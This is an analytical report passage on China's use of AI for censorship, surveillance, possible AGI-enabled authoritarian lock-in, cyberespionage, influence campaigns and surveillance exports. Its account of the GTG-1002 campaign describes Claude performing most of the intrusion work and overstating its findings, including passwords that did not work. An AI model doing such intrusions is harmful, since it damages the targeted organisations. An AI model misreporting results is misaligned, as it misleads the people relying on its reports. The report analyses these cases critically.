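Chinese censorship also affects foreign models, though less directly. Researchers writing in Nature found more than three million Chinese-language documents with links to state media in CulturaX, a public dataset that developers use to train language models. Fortune (2026) reported their findings in August, along with other evidence that American companies' models can pick up the Party's version of events. It added that none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. An earlier study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, found signs of censorship in every model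 it tested, and warned that Chinese speakers abroad might receive information that the Chinese state had shaped for people in China.

There is little sign so far that censorship has held Chinese AI back. Some people once hoped it would, because a developer cannot easily make a model both brilliant and obedient. But ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early review, found that the controls had not ruined the models' ability to answer open-ended questions, and that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. DeepSeek's later success is further evidence that a company can build a very good model and still follow the rules. Models that avoid topics such as Tiananmen Square can still write excellent software, including software for the police.

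### Models that censor and watch

Censors can also use language models. Older systems search for forbidden words, so people evade these systems with puns, nicknames or historical comparisons. A language model can often identify what a post means even if the post contains no forbidden word, and it can process far more posts than a person can.

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples of Chinese text that someone seemed to be using to train or instruct a model for censorship. The instructions asked a language model to flag sensitive material about politics, society and the military, and gave the highest priority to subjects such as pollution, financial fraud and labor disputes. One example was a complaint about corrupt police officers extorting money from business owners. Another used an old saying, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which can describe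 what happens to a leader's followers when he loses power.

A security researcher found the data in an unprotected database on a Baidu server, with entries as recent as December 2024. Nobody has established who made it, and a customer of Baidu's cloud service could have put it there. The dataset is good evidence that someone was building an AI censorship system to detect much more than direct attacks on the party, but it is not evidence that a government office or a social media company was using one.

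Besides image censorship, ASPI's report *The party's AI* covers online information control, criminal justice and the activities of Chinese companies abroad. It describes a government deploying AI at each stage of criminal justice, from policing and mass surveillance to "smart courts", where software helps to handle cases. If the police use AI to identify a suspect and the court then relies on AI to assess the case, a mistake or a political instruction could pass through both stages without anyone questioning it. In a country without independent judges, the defendant would have little chance of correcting it.

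The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, supported the research (Human Rights Foundation, *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025). That does not make the findings wrong. More importantly, evidence that a court or police force uses a system does not show how much difference the system makes. Measuring that would require a study of language models like the one Beraja and colleagues did of facial recognition.

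In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned several accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when Uyghurs or other people considered "high-risk" were traveling. Another wanted promotional material for a tool that would scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built either system.

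An earlier OpenAI report, from February 2025, described a social media monitoring tool that was closer to a working product. A group of users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for the tool and to write what looked like sales pitches for it. They claimed that it sent the Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. OpenAI could not confirm this either, and people trying to sell surveillance software have a reason to exaggerate.

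These cases show what some officials and contractors want. A proposal to track Uyghur travelers, for example, looks very much like an attempt to extend what the IJOP already did. But such cases are much weaker evidence of actual use than a signed contract, which is itself weaker evidence than an app that officers carry.

The cases also complicate the argument for an American lead, because American developers can be ahead and still supply the Party-state's contractors with a model that is good enough. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, yet these users got access to it. OpenAI could close their accounts, but it could do nothing about the monitoring tool, which seemed to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

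### What present systems still do badly

Surveillance in China works much better for finding protesters afterward than for preventing protests. In November 2022, an apartment fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many people blamed the pandemic lockdown for delaying the rescue, and crowds protested in Urumqi and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. The police had cameras, phone data and, in Xinjiang, the most intrusive surveillance system in the country, but did not stop the crowds from gathering. Over the following days, they used phone records and facial recognition to trace people who had been there.

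This still helps the party, because someone who expects a visit from the police next week may stay at home. That is probably part of why Beraja and colleagues found less unrest where the police had more AI. But deterrence works badly when many people become angry at once and believe that everyone else will protest.

The systems are also bad at telling threats from harmless behavior. Police in Xinjiang apparently feared that residents who used a lot of electricity might be making bombs, though such residents are far more likely to be running a heater. The authorities seem to have tolerated these mistakes because the innocent people they harmed were Uyghurs. The party was willing to detain hundreds of thousands of people in the region, so precision hardly mattered there. It would matter more in Shanghai or Beijing, where detaining people on such flimsy grounds could turn loyal citizens against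 the party and disrupt the economy.

False alarms use up police time as well. Officers had to investigate each of the 24,412 people named that week in June 2017. More cameras and databases produce more names, so they can add to police work unless software can also do the investigating. A language model might read a suspect's messages and explain the strange electricity bill, but present models make things up, and an officer who has to check every answer saves less time.

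Chatbot censorship lets through many answers on sensitive subjects and blocks some harmless requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek's model about sensitive subjects in Chinese, it answered nearly two thirds of the time. It also refused to give them travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Developers abroad can also train the refusals away, as Perplexity did with R1.

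Censors also have to keep up with people who invent new ways to say forbidden things. A model trained on last year's jokes will miss some of this year's, so someone has to notice a new joke, decide that it is dangerous and update the model. Officials risk punishment if they block too little, but blocking too much may hide complaints that the leadership would want to hear about. Current AI can apply the party's judgment to millions of posts, but people still have to make that judgment and visit offenders at home.

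## Whether AGI could make repression permanent

The censors who make these judgments and the officers who visit people at home could also stop obeying. The political scientist Milan Svolik describes a dictator's relationship with his armed forces as a bargain. A ruler who faces a hostile population needs armed men to hold it down, but their weapons and organization would also let them overthrow him, so he has to keep them satisfied with money, privileges or a say in policy. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

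Uprisings also tend to succeed when enforcers refuse to act. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German police and soldiers in the city did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. But one refusal is not enough, as General Xu Qinxian's case shows. Earlier that year, he had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the party imprisoned him and other commanders obeyed.

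So far, AI has not freed regimes from relying on people willing to use force. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Women kept breaking it, and millions of people still took to the streets in January 2026. The regime survived because armed men, including foreign militias, were willing to fire on the crowds. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

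### How AGI could replace the enforcers

Of the people who carry out repression, AGI would probably replace censors, analysts and informers first. It could read messages, follow up leads and talk to suspects online under a false name, which is most of their work. It might find the organizers of a protest while they were still looking for supporters.

An AGI could also watch the enforcers. A colonel who wants to overthrow his president has to find out which other officers agree with him, without any of them reporting him. If an AGI read every officer's messages and tracked who met whom, he could hardly ask without being detected. The ruler would still need soldiers, but they would find it much harder to organize against him. This may be the most important step, because it does not require robots.

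Replacing soldiers is harder. Arresting people is physical work, which AGI can't do without machines, so a state would need huge numbers of armed drones and robots. People would have to build and repair these until machines could do that too. In the meantime, the ruler would still depend on his generals, who might guess what he was planning and would then have a reason to use their leverage before they lost it.

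Finally, AGI could change what happens when a ruler dies. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) considers succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners, and within a few years of Mao's death Deng Xiaoping had begun to dismantle Mao's economic system. Caplan therefore thinks the great technological danger is any technology that helps solve the succession problem.

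A ruler might prolong his control by living longer. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, recalls that microphones at a military parade in September 2025 picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. With AGI, a ruler could also leave instructions for a system to enforce long after his death.

### How long it could last

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI might produce lock-in, where a society's institutions or values become so stable that nobody can change them. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. An AGI could keep an exact digital record of those wishes, along with systems that could work out what the founders would have wanted in a new situation. It could store copies in many places, compare them regularly and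 repair any that had changed. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years.

For this to work, the founders must be able to give an AGI the aims they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The institution must also be powerful enough to defeat any internal opponent, and no outside power can be strong enough to destroy it. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution. China alone would not meet that condition unless it already dominated other countries.

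Claims about such long periods are hard to evaluate. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in among the weak points of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* has since provided a more detailed argument, but it remains untested. In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, the original poster doubted that any such system could outlast a hundred generations. One commenter replied that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people more docile.

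Caplan put the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%, a figure he discussed on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower. Neither estimate is specific to China. If AGI kept the Communist Party in power for another hundred years, only inside China, that would fall far short of world government but would still be permanent for nearly everyone alive there now. This weaker claim matters most for the argument about a China-first AGI, and it requires much less to be true.

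### Why reading is cheap and judging is not

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, show how many people close surveillance used to require. By common estimates, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and 180,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one staff member for every 180 people and one informer for every 90. At the same rates, China would need almost 8 million staff and more than 15 million informers.

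Reading people's messages by machine would cost very little by comparison. Developers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Suppose that:

- each of China's 1.4 billion people sends 50 messages a day;
- the average message is 30 tokens long;
- a model can read a million tokens for $0.10.

These inputs are assumptions. The first is probably too high, since according to Law China had 1.05 billion internet users in 2023. The price is realistic for a small model, as Google charged developers $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025. A police ministry running a model on its own chips would have different costs.

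On these assumptions, the model would read 2.1 trillion tokens a day for $210,000, or about $77 million a year. Writing a five-token verdict on each message, at $0.40 per million tokens, would add $140,000 a day. With a model thirty times as expensive, the reading would cost about $2.3 billion a year. That is little more than 1% of the 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) that China spent on "stability maintenance", or domestic security, in 2019, according to a Taiwanese estimate that Law cites.

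Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced this spending. That is not surprising if most of the money pays for people who decide how to respond to suspicious behavior and then carry out the response.

Deciding who is a threat is hard because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and a population in which one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. In China, that would mean 140,000 threats. If the system were right about 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people, it would catch nearly all the threats but also flag about 14 million innocent people, so roughly 99 out of every 100 people flagged would be innocent. If each case took one officer a day to investigate, checking everyone once would keep more than 50,000 officers busy for a year.

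Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this problem, since no amount of processing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. This seems too strong. The arithmetic depends on the error rate, and a 99.99% accurate system would flag only about 140,000 innocent people, or one for each genuine threat. An AGI could approach that accuracy by investigating each flagged person itself. If it spent $10 on computing for each of the 14 million, for example to read years of old messages and check where the person had been, the total would be about $140 million.

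However good an AGI was at investigating, it could not find a plan that did not exist yet. Many of the people who held up blank paper in November 2022 had probably not intended to protest a week earlier, so their messages would have revealed no plan. And after an AGI had identified suspects, people or machines would still have to arrest them.

### People who hide what they think

A second objection is that repression degrades the data that AI learns from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who are afraid of punishment stop saying what they think, so censorship software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from and becomes worse at recognizing it.

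Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested this. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. The model's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, which is when the government needs it most. Adding more data from the same censored source hardly helped. Adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers helped significantly, because they said things there that Weibo users avoided.

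So free countries may be unintentionally improving Chinese censorship. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, want researchers and governments to take this problem more seriously. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly and avoid the puns common inside China, so that censors cannot collect examples of them. He also notes that foreign posts only partly make up for the missing data, because people in China use different slang.

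*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI might give authoritarian rulers a false appearance of consensus while public anger builds. Democratic leaders learn from elections, newspapers and protests when a policy has failed. Authoritarian leaders have fewer such signals, and they lose another if software deletes complaints as soon as they appear. Officials make this worse by hiding bad news. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic, but officials in Wuhan did not use it at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. They punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting that there were no new cases.

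Much of Yang's evidence probably does not carry over to AGI. His test used a model that had to learn from examples what counted as sensitive. A person who has lived in China can often understand a new political joke the first time they hear it, and by definition an AGI could do this about as well. It could also get around dishonest officials, for example by reading hospital records instead of asking the government of Wuhan whether there was an epidemic.

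An AGI would have more trouble learning opinions that people never express. It could guess them from what people buy, search for or avoid, but people who knew this would change their behavior too. If the ruler trained the AGI to uphold the party line and corrected it whenever it reported bad news, it could also end up telling him what he wanted to hear, like the flatterers around him. He could keep an honest version for his own use, but he might not want one.

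All this suggests that a dictatorship with AGI might still govern badly, but it is much weaker evidence that the dictatorship would fall. One reader replied to Farrell that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what people think. It survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions of people. Ignorance is most dangerous to a regime when it leads to an uprising that soldiers refuse to put down, so a ruler with obedient machines could misjudge the public completely and still stay in power.

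### Whoever runs the machines

An AGI that replaced a million police officers would make its operators extremely powerful. The ruler would then face a new version of Svolik's bargain, depending on a few engineers and security officials instead of an army.

Chinese officials have already used a monitoring system for their own ends on a small scale. During the pandemic, every resident had a health code on their phone, and a red code meant that they could not travel. In 2022, depositors in Henan province who could not withdraw their money from several rural banks wanted to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider this the clearest case of political manipulation of the codes, which damaged trust in the system.

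This objection holds up better than the others when applied to AGI, and may even become stronger. A president can watch how his generals behave, but he can't look at a model's parameters and see whom it would obey in a crisis. He would have to rely on experts, or on a second AI that other experts had built. Other party leaders might also insist on controlling the AGI jointly, because one man who controlled an AGI that did the party's work would no longer need the party.

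But a coup by the head of the AI program would probably replace one dictator with another, who would inherit the same machines, so it threatens the ruler more than the system of repression. A coup would help ordinary people mainly if rival factions blocked each other long enough that one of them had to seek public support.

### People without work

AGI could also unsettle the regime by putting hundreds of millions of Chinese people out of work. The government is already worried enough about this to publicize court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Law adds that a slowing economy makes security spending harder to sustain just as unrest makes more of it necessary.

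Much depends on whether mass unemployment comes before robot police and soldiers. AGI can do office work before anyone has built a robot army, so millions of people might lose their jobs while the government still relied on human police, some of them with unemployed relatives. That would be a dangerous period for the party. Once machines had replaced both workers and soldiers, the unemployed would have much less power, because strikes would achieve nothing and there would be no soldiers to sympathize with them. A government with AGI might also be rich enough to pay people to stay quiet. No country has lost most of its jobs to AI, so there is no direct evidence about how people would react.

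### Other countries

Caplan thinks that rival states make it harder for totalitarian regimes to last. A regime that isolates its future leaders from the outside world falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn from abroad, they may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so he considers any movement toward one the great political danger.

AGI weakens this argument. China has sent many students abroad to learn science and engineering, but a government with AGI could do research at home without exposing anybody to foreign ideas. It could become more isolated without becoming poorer or weaker.

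Other countries could still deter Beijing from trying to conquer them, shelter exiles, or show people in China a different way of life. But foreign rivals rarely remove a well-armed government. North Korea has had much richer and stronger enemies for decades, and the Kim family is still in power. Rival states are therefore a strong objection to global lock-in but a weak one to permanent Communist Party rule in China.

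### What a secure regime might do

One writer who favors an American lead argued in 2026 that an entrenched Communist Party might become less repressive, because rulers police speech mainly out of fear of losing power. If AGI made rebellion hopeless and everyone knew it, the party could tolerate criticism and even some protests. It would have less reason to punish people for what they thought, because small drones could incapacitate anyone who became violent. AGI might also help a centrally planned economy avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. On this view, most people might live fairly well.

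The writer was tentative about this, with good reason, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control just because they were secure. Since 2012, the Communist Party has been richer and better armed than ever before, yet it has tightened control over speech. One could reply that Xi feels less secure than he looks, but it is hard to say what would make a ruler feel secure enough.

A deeper objection is that repression has purposes besides keeping a government in power. *The Totalitarian Threat* (Caplan, 2008) argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that the main function of the brutality was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. The camps in Xinjiang fit this description at least partly, since the authorities used them for political indoctrination as well as detention. A government that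 wants to change what people believe has a reason to continue repression even if nobody can threaten it, and AGI would make the government better at persuasion.

The same writer thought the larger loss would be moral progress. People have gradually extended their concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. Most of these changes began with a minority whose views offended the powerful. If a few party leaders controlled the future, people might be comfortable but unable to correct moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Freedom to criticize the government is also worth less if criticism can't change anything.

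Some readers doubted that the West would do better. Western countries have produced humane moral ideas but also cruel ones, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, and their politics might not stay pluralist after AGI either. The writer's evidence that Western societies are better at moral progress was also mostly impressionistic. Taiwan is a more useful comparison because it shares much of China's cultural heritage but has become a liberal democracy, which suggests that the obstacle in China is the party's rule rather than Chinese culture.

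How much moral progress would stop depends on whether rulers could still change course. Deng was able to reverse many of Mao's policies because nothing Mao left behind could overrule him. A party that used AGI only to protect itself could still reform from above if a later leader wanted to. But if Mao had left behind an AGI that pursued his aims and that nobody could switch off, Deng could not have changed course even if the whole party had supported him.

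## Cyberespionage, influence operations and exported surveillance

The Party-state does not command the police, courts and telephone companies abroad as it does at home, so it has to break into networks, win over people who are free to ignore it, or sell its surveillance tools to governments that want them. It was doing all three before language models could help, and that record is a baseline for judging what AI adds.

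### Chinese hacking before AI

Two campaigns, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, show what Chinese hackers could do with little or no help from AI. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon had broken into companies that supply American communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because these networks held little worth spying on, the agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt the services during a crisis or war with the United States. China denies involvement.

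Salt Typhoon, which became public later that year, was an espionage campaign. The hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, collected records of who had called whom, and intercepted some calls and messages of senior political figures. In August 2025, the FBI said the hackers had hit at least 200 American organizations and had been active in 80 countries.

The Party-state got inside American infrastructure without AGI. Its main shortage was probably skilled people to maintain access to hundreds of networks and read the data collected. AI could help most with this work.

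### What GTG-1002 did with Claude

The best public evidence that China already uses AI for cyberespionage is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the accounts as it found them, over about ten days.

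Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on intrusion work. People still chose the targets and approved the riskier decisions, such as what to steal. In one example, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

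The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often overstated what it had found, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. The 80% to 90% figure measures effort rather than success, and a few intrusions out of about 30 attempts do not show that Claude breached anything a competent human team could not have.

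Outside researchers had other doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security specialist, complained that the report contained none of the technical traces that others would need to look for the same attack. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence. Anthropic holds the evidence that the Chinese state was behind the attack, and nobody else has been able to check it.

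The central claim that hackers can hand most of their routine work to an AI has since become easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A politically motivated hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The evidence now covers more than one case, though it still comes from a single company.

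An American lead in AI did not keep GTG-1002, or the contractors who used ChatGPT, from getting a good model. But if GTG-1002 had used an equally good Chinese model on Chinese computers, nobody outside China could have read its instructions or closed its accounts. That is a real drawback for the rest of the world of China having such a model, but it would exist even if China were not first.

### Whether Beijing would get first use

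Being first matters more for a model that finds unknown software flaws. When Anthropic warned about a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, it assumed that the Party-state would have had first access to it.

Since September 2021, China has required any company that learns of a security flaw in a network product it supplies to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The same rule bars anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's supplier. The ministry can therefore learn about a flaw before most of the people the flaw endangers. In 2022, Microsoft warned that the rule might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws for use in attacks.

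Ding concedes in ChinAI that Anthropic's claim has some validity, but he quotes a study that found the rule unclear about who counts as a supplier, how closely a researcher must work with one before the rule applies, and how serious a flaw has to be. According to the study, Chinese researchers were still helping to disclose flaws, and the ministry probably could not handle all the reports the rule seems to require. A model that found thousands of flaws a month would make that problem much worse, unless the ministry used a similar model to sort them.

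The rule also has a gap. If DeepSeek used a new model to find flaws in Firefox, it might have no duty to report them, because it does not supply Firefox. But officials may expect more than the text requires. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program included in much of the world's software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later from someone else. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber threat information.

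A Chinese developer that remembered this would probably tell the ministry early. The ministry would then have a list of flaws, but not the model that found them. To use the model, the state would have to rely on its wider power over companies, which is strong in practice but slower and less certain than a two-day deadline. First use by the Party-state is therefore likely, but this is an inference that Anthropic presents as a fact.

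### Attackers and defenders

Even being the first to use such models would bring little advantage if they helped defenders more than attackers. Mythos has already helped Firefox's developers fix bugs much faster, and Ding notes that the work showed many of their systems were already fairly secure. He cites a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that when both sides invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later.

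Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss.

| Share of flaws attackers find | Share of flaws defenders find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |

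When both sides improve from 10% to 50%, the program becomes less safe, but it becomes safer again as both approach 100%. The last two rows support Anthropic because, when one side has a much better model, the number of usable flaws differs ninefold depending on which side has it.

The calculation assumes that a fix protects everyone as soon as it exists. That is roughly true of a browser that updates itself, but much less true of a water company with equipment from 2009. Volt Typhoon exploited old office routers that their manufacturers had stopped updating, and no model can help defenders who never install a fix. The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report likewise relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated devices, and none depended on a new kind of attack. Hackers with much weaker models can break into badly defended targets, so a Chinese Mythos would have mattered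 most against well-defended ones, and for a few months.

Besides finding more flaws, AGI could do the checking that slowed GTG-1002 down, keep watch inside thousands of networks, and read every stolen message. Defenders could also use AGI to replace old software and look for intruders around the clock, so an equally good American AGI would offset part of this. The main obstacle to sabotage is not technical. If Volt Typhoon had access to American utilities for five years and left them running, Beijing presumably had reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation. AGI would remove that fear only if it also protected China from retaliation.

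### Covert campaigns and their audiences

Chinese influence campaigns have been far less successful than Chinese hacking. The best-known one, Spamouflage, is a network of fake accounts that praises the Party-state and attacks its critics. In August 2023, Meta removed about 7,700 of the network's Facebook accounts, linked the network to Chinese law enforcement, and described it as the largest known operation of its kind. Hardly any real people saw its posts. When Google removed the network's YouTube channels in 2022, most had no subscribers, and more than 80% of the videos had fewer than 100 views.

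Language models could plausibly fix part of this, because Spamouflage's posts were often clumsy and repetitive. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University made public documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy had designed a system that used AI, including DeepSeek's models, to write messages for particular readers and run fake accounts that could hold a conversation. The documents describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such campaigns. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but nobody has shown that its accounts changed many minds.

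OpenAI has been able to observe several Chinese operations because they used ChatGPT. In June 2025, it described ten cases of misuse, about four of which probably came from China. One operation wrote both posts and the replies to them to simulate discussion. Its staff also used ChatGPT to write their performance reviews. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said that operations had generally not attracted more engagement by using AI. An operation that OpenAI had reported in February was more successful, placing Spanish-language articles critical of the United States in established Latin American news outlets, sometimes as paid content.

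Anthropic found much the same in 2026. It describes nine influence operations from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere, but does not list China among their origins. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little response. The operations that reached real audiences had established outlets behind them, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian propaganda every day. In one case, a Turkish company's fake Malaysian news site republished articles from sources including China's Xinhua and CGTN, and removed any sign that they came from state media.

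These audiences may be small partly because the companies interrupted the campaigns. Anthropic sees an operation while people are preparing it, and says it can't see what happens once the material is online. But Spamouflage had years to find readers and mostly failed.

A campaign against a single person can do harm without reaching an audience, so view counts don't measure that harm. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement. The user's notes described hundreds of staff who harassed critics of the Party-state abroad. According to the notes, they once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident living in the United States. An AI that can write a convincing official letter in any language makes this kind of harassment easier.

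### Persuading a volunteer and reaching a public

Experiments show that AI is very good at changing people's minds once it has their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without knowing which, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes.

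The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, but the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

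Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study how the AI would have handled their earlier conversations. They improved a little, though not by a statistically significant amount, and still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, both of which would help a propagandist.

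The setting was much less like propaganda, because participants had volunteered, received about £12 an hour, and had to pay attention. A social media user can scroll past a stranger's post about Taiwan in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people's exposure to messages varies far more than the messages' persuasiveness, so reaching more people can matter more than making the messages more persuasive.

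Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

If a foreign government managed to draw one in every hundred adults into a conversation like these, with the same results, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale. That shift would shrink to about 0.02 points after most of a year. It could matter in a very close vote held just after the conversations, but it would fall far short of controlling public opinion.

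AGI might solve the problem of reach in ways that better writing cannot. It could run an entertaining channel for years, or keep up friendships with a million people at once. The experiments used single conversations between strangers, so we can infer little from them about how persuasive a trusted companion would be. Platforms could still demand proof that an account belongs to a person. But a government could avoid that check by influencing people through its country's AI, if they already chose to use it, so the spread of Chinese models may matter more than fake accounts.

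### Who buys Chinese surveillance

The Party-state's methods can also spread through ordinary trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The researchers compiled the deals from a Carnegie Endowment bibliography, company websites and news coverage, and research assistants checked each one.

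The totals are too close to suggest Chinese dominance, but the two countries' customers differed. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy had made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy had made 1.6 with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for factors such as wealth and distance, and for the pattern in China's other high-technology exports. They found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, and that American sales showed no such difference.

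The timing of purchases suggests that buyers wanted Chinese surveillance AI to control unrest. In autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more unrest in a year was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying it that same year, depending on the control variables. The lowest of these estimates is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern also appeared in purchases of Chinese weapons, but not in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in purchases of other advanced technology from China.

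The quality of elections later declined more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused this. A ruler who has decided to crush the opposition may buy cameras and rig the next election as part of the same plan. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of similar size, although that estimate is less precise.

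Their evidence on entrenchment is weaker still. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. These data therefore don't establish Anthropic's claim that Chinese exports have entrenched authoritarianism abroad. They show which countries buy and when, but not that the governments buying would otherwise have fallen.

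The internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, whom Ding quotes in ChinAI, doubt that China can spread authoritarian values by exporting internet infrastructure. They argue that Chinese-style infrastructure should not increase repression by governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. The trade data fit this view quite well, since mature democracies bought Chinese systems without any clear decline in the quality of their elections.

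But surveillance infrastructure can do harm even if it doesn't change what a government wants. Some governments already want to repress their people but lack the means. Many weak democracies also have leaders who would like more power, and a working surveillance system might tempt them to take it.

Since the years covered by the trade data, governments have found a cheaper way to get such systems. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's investigations, that a single consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathers data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on people. The Malian government did not need a Chinese supplier or a Chinese model for this. A religious affairs intelligence office in China also used Claude, and reportedly replaced many teams of analysts with a single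 office that produces thousands of investigations a month.

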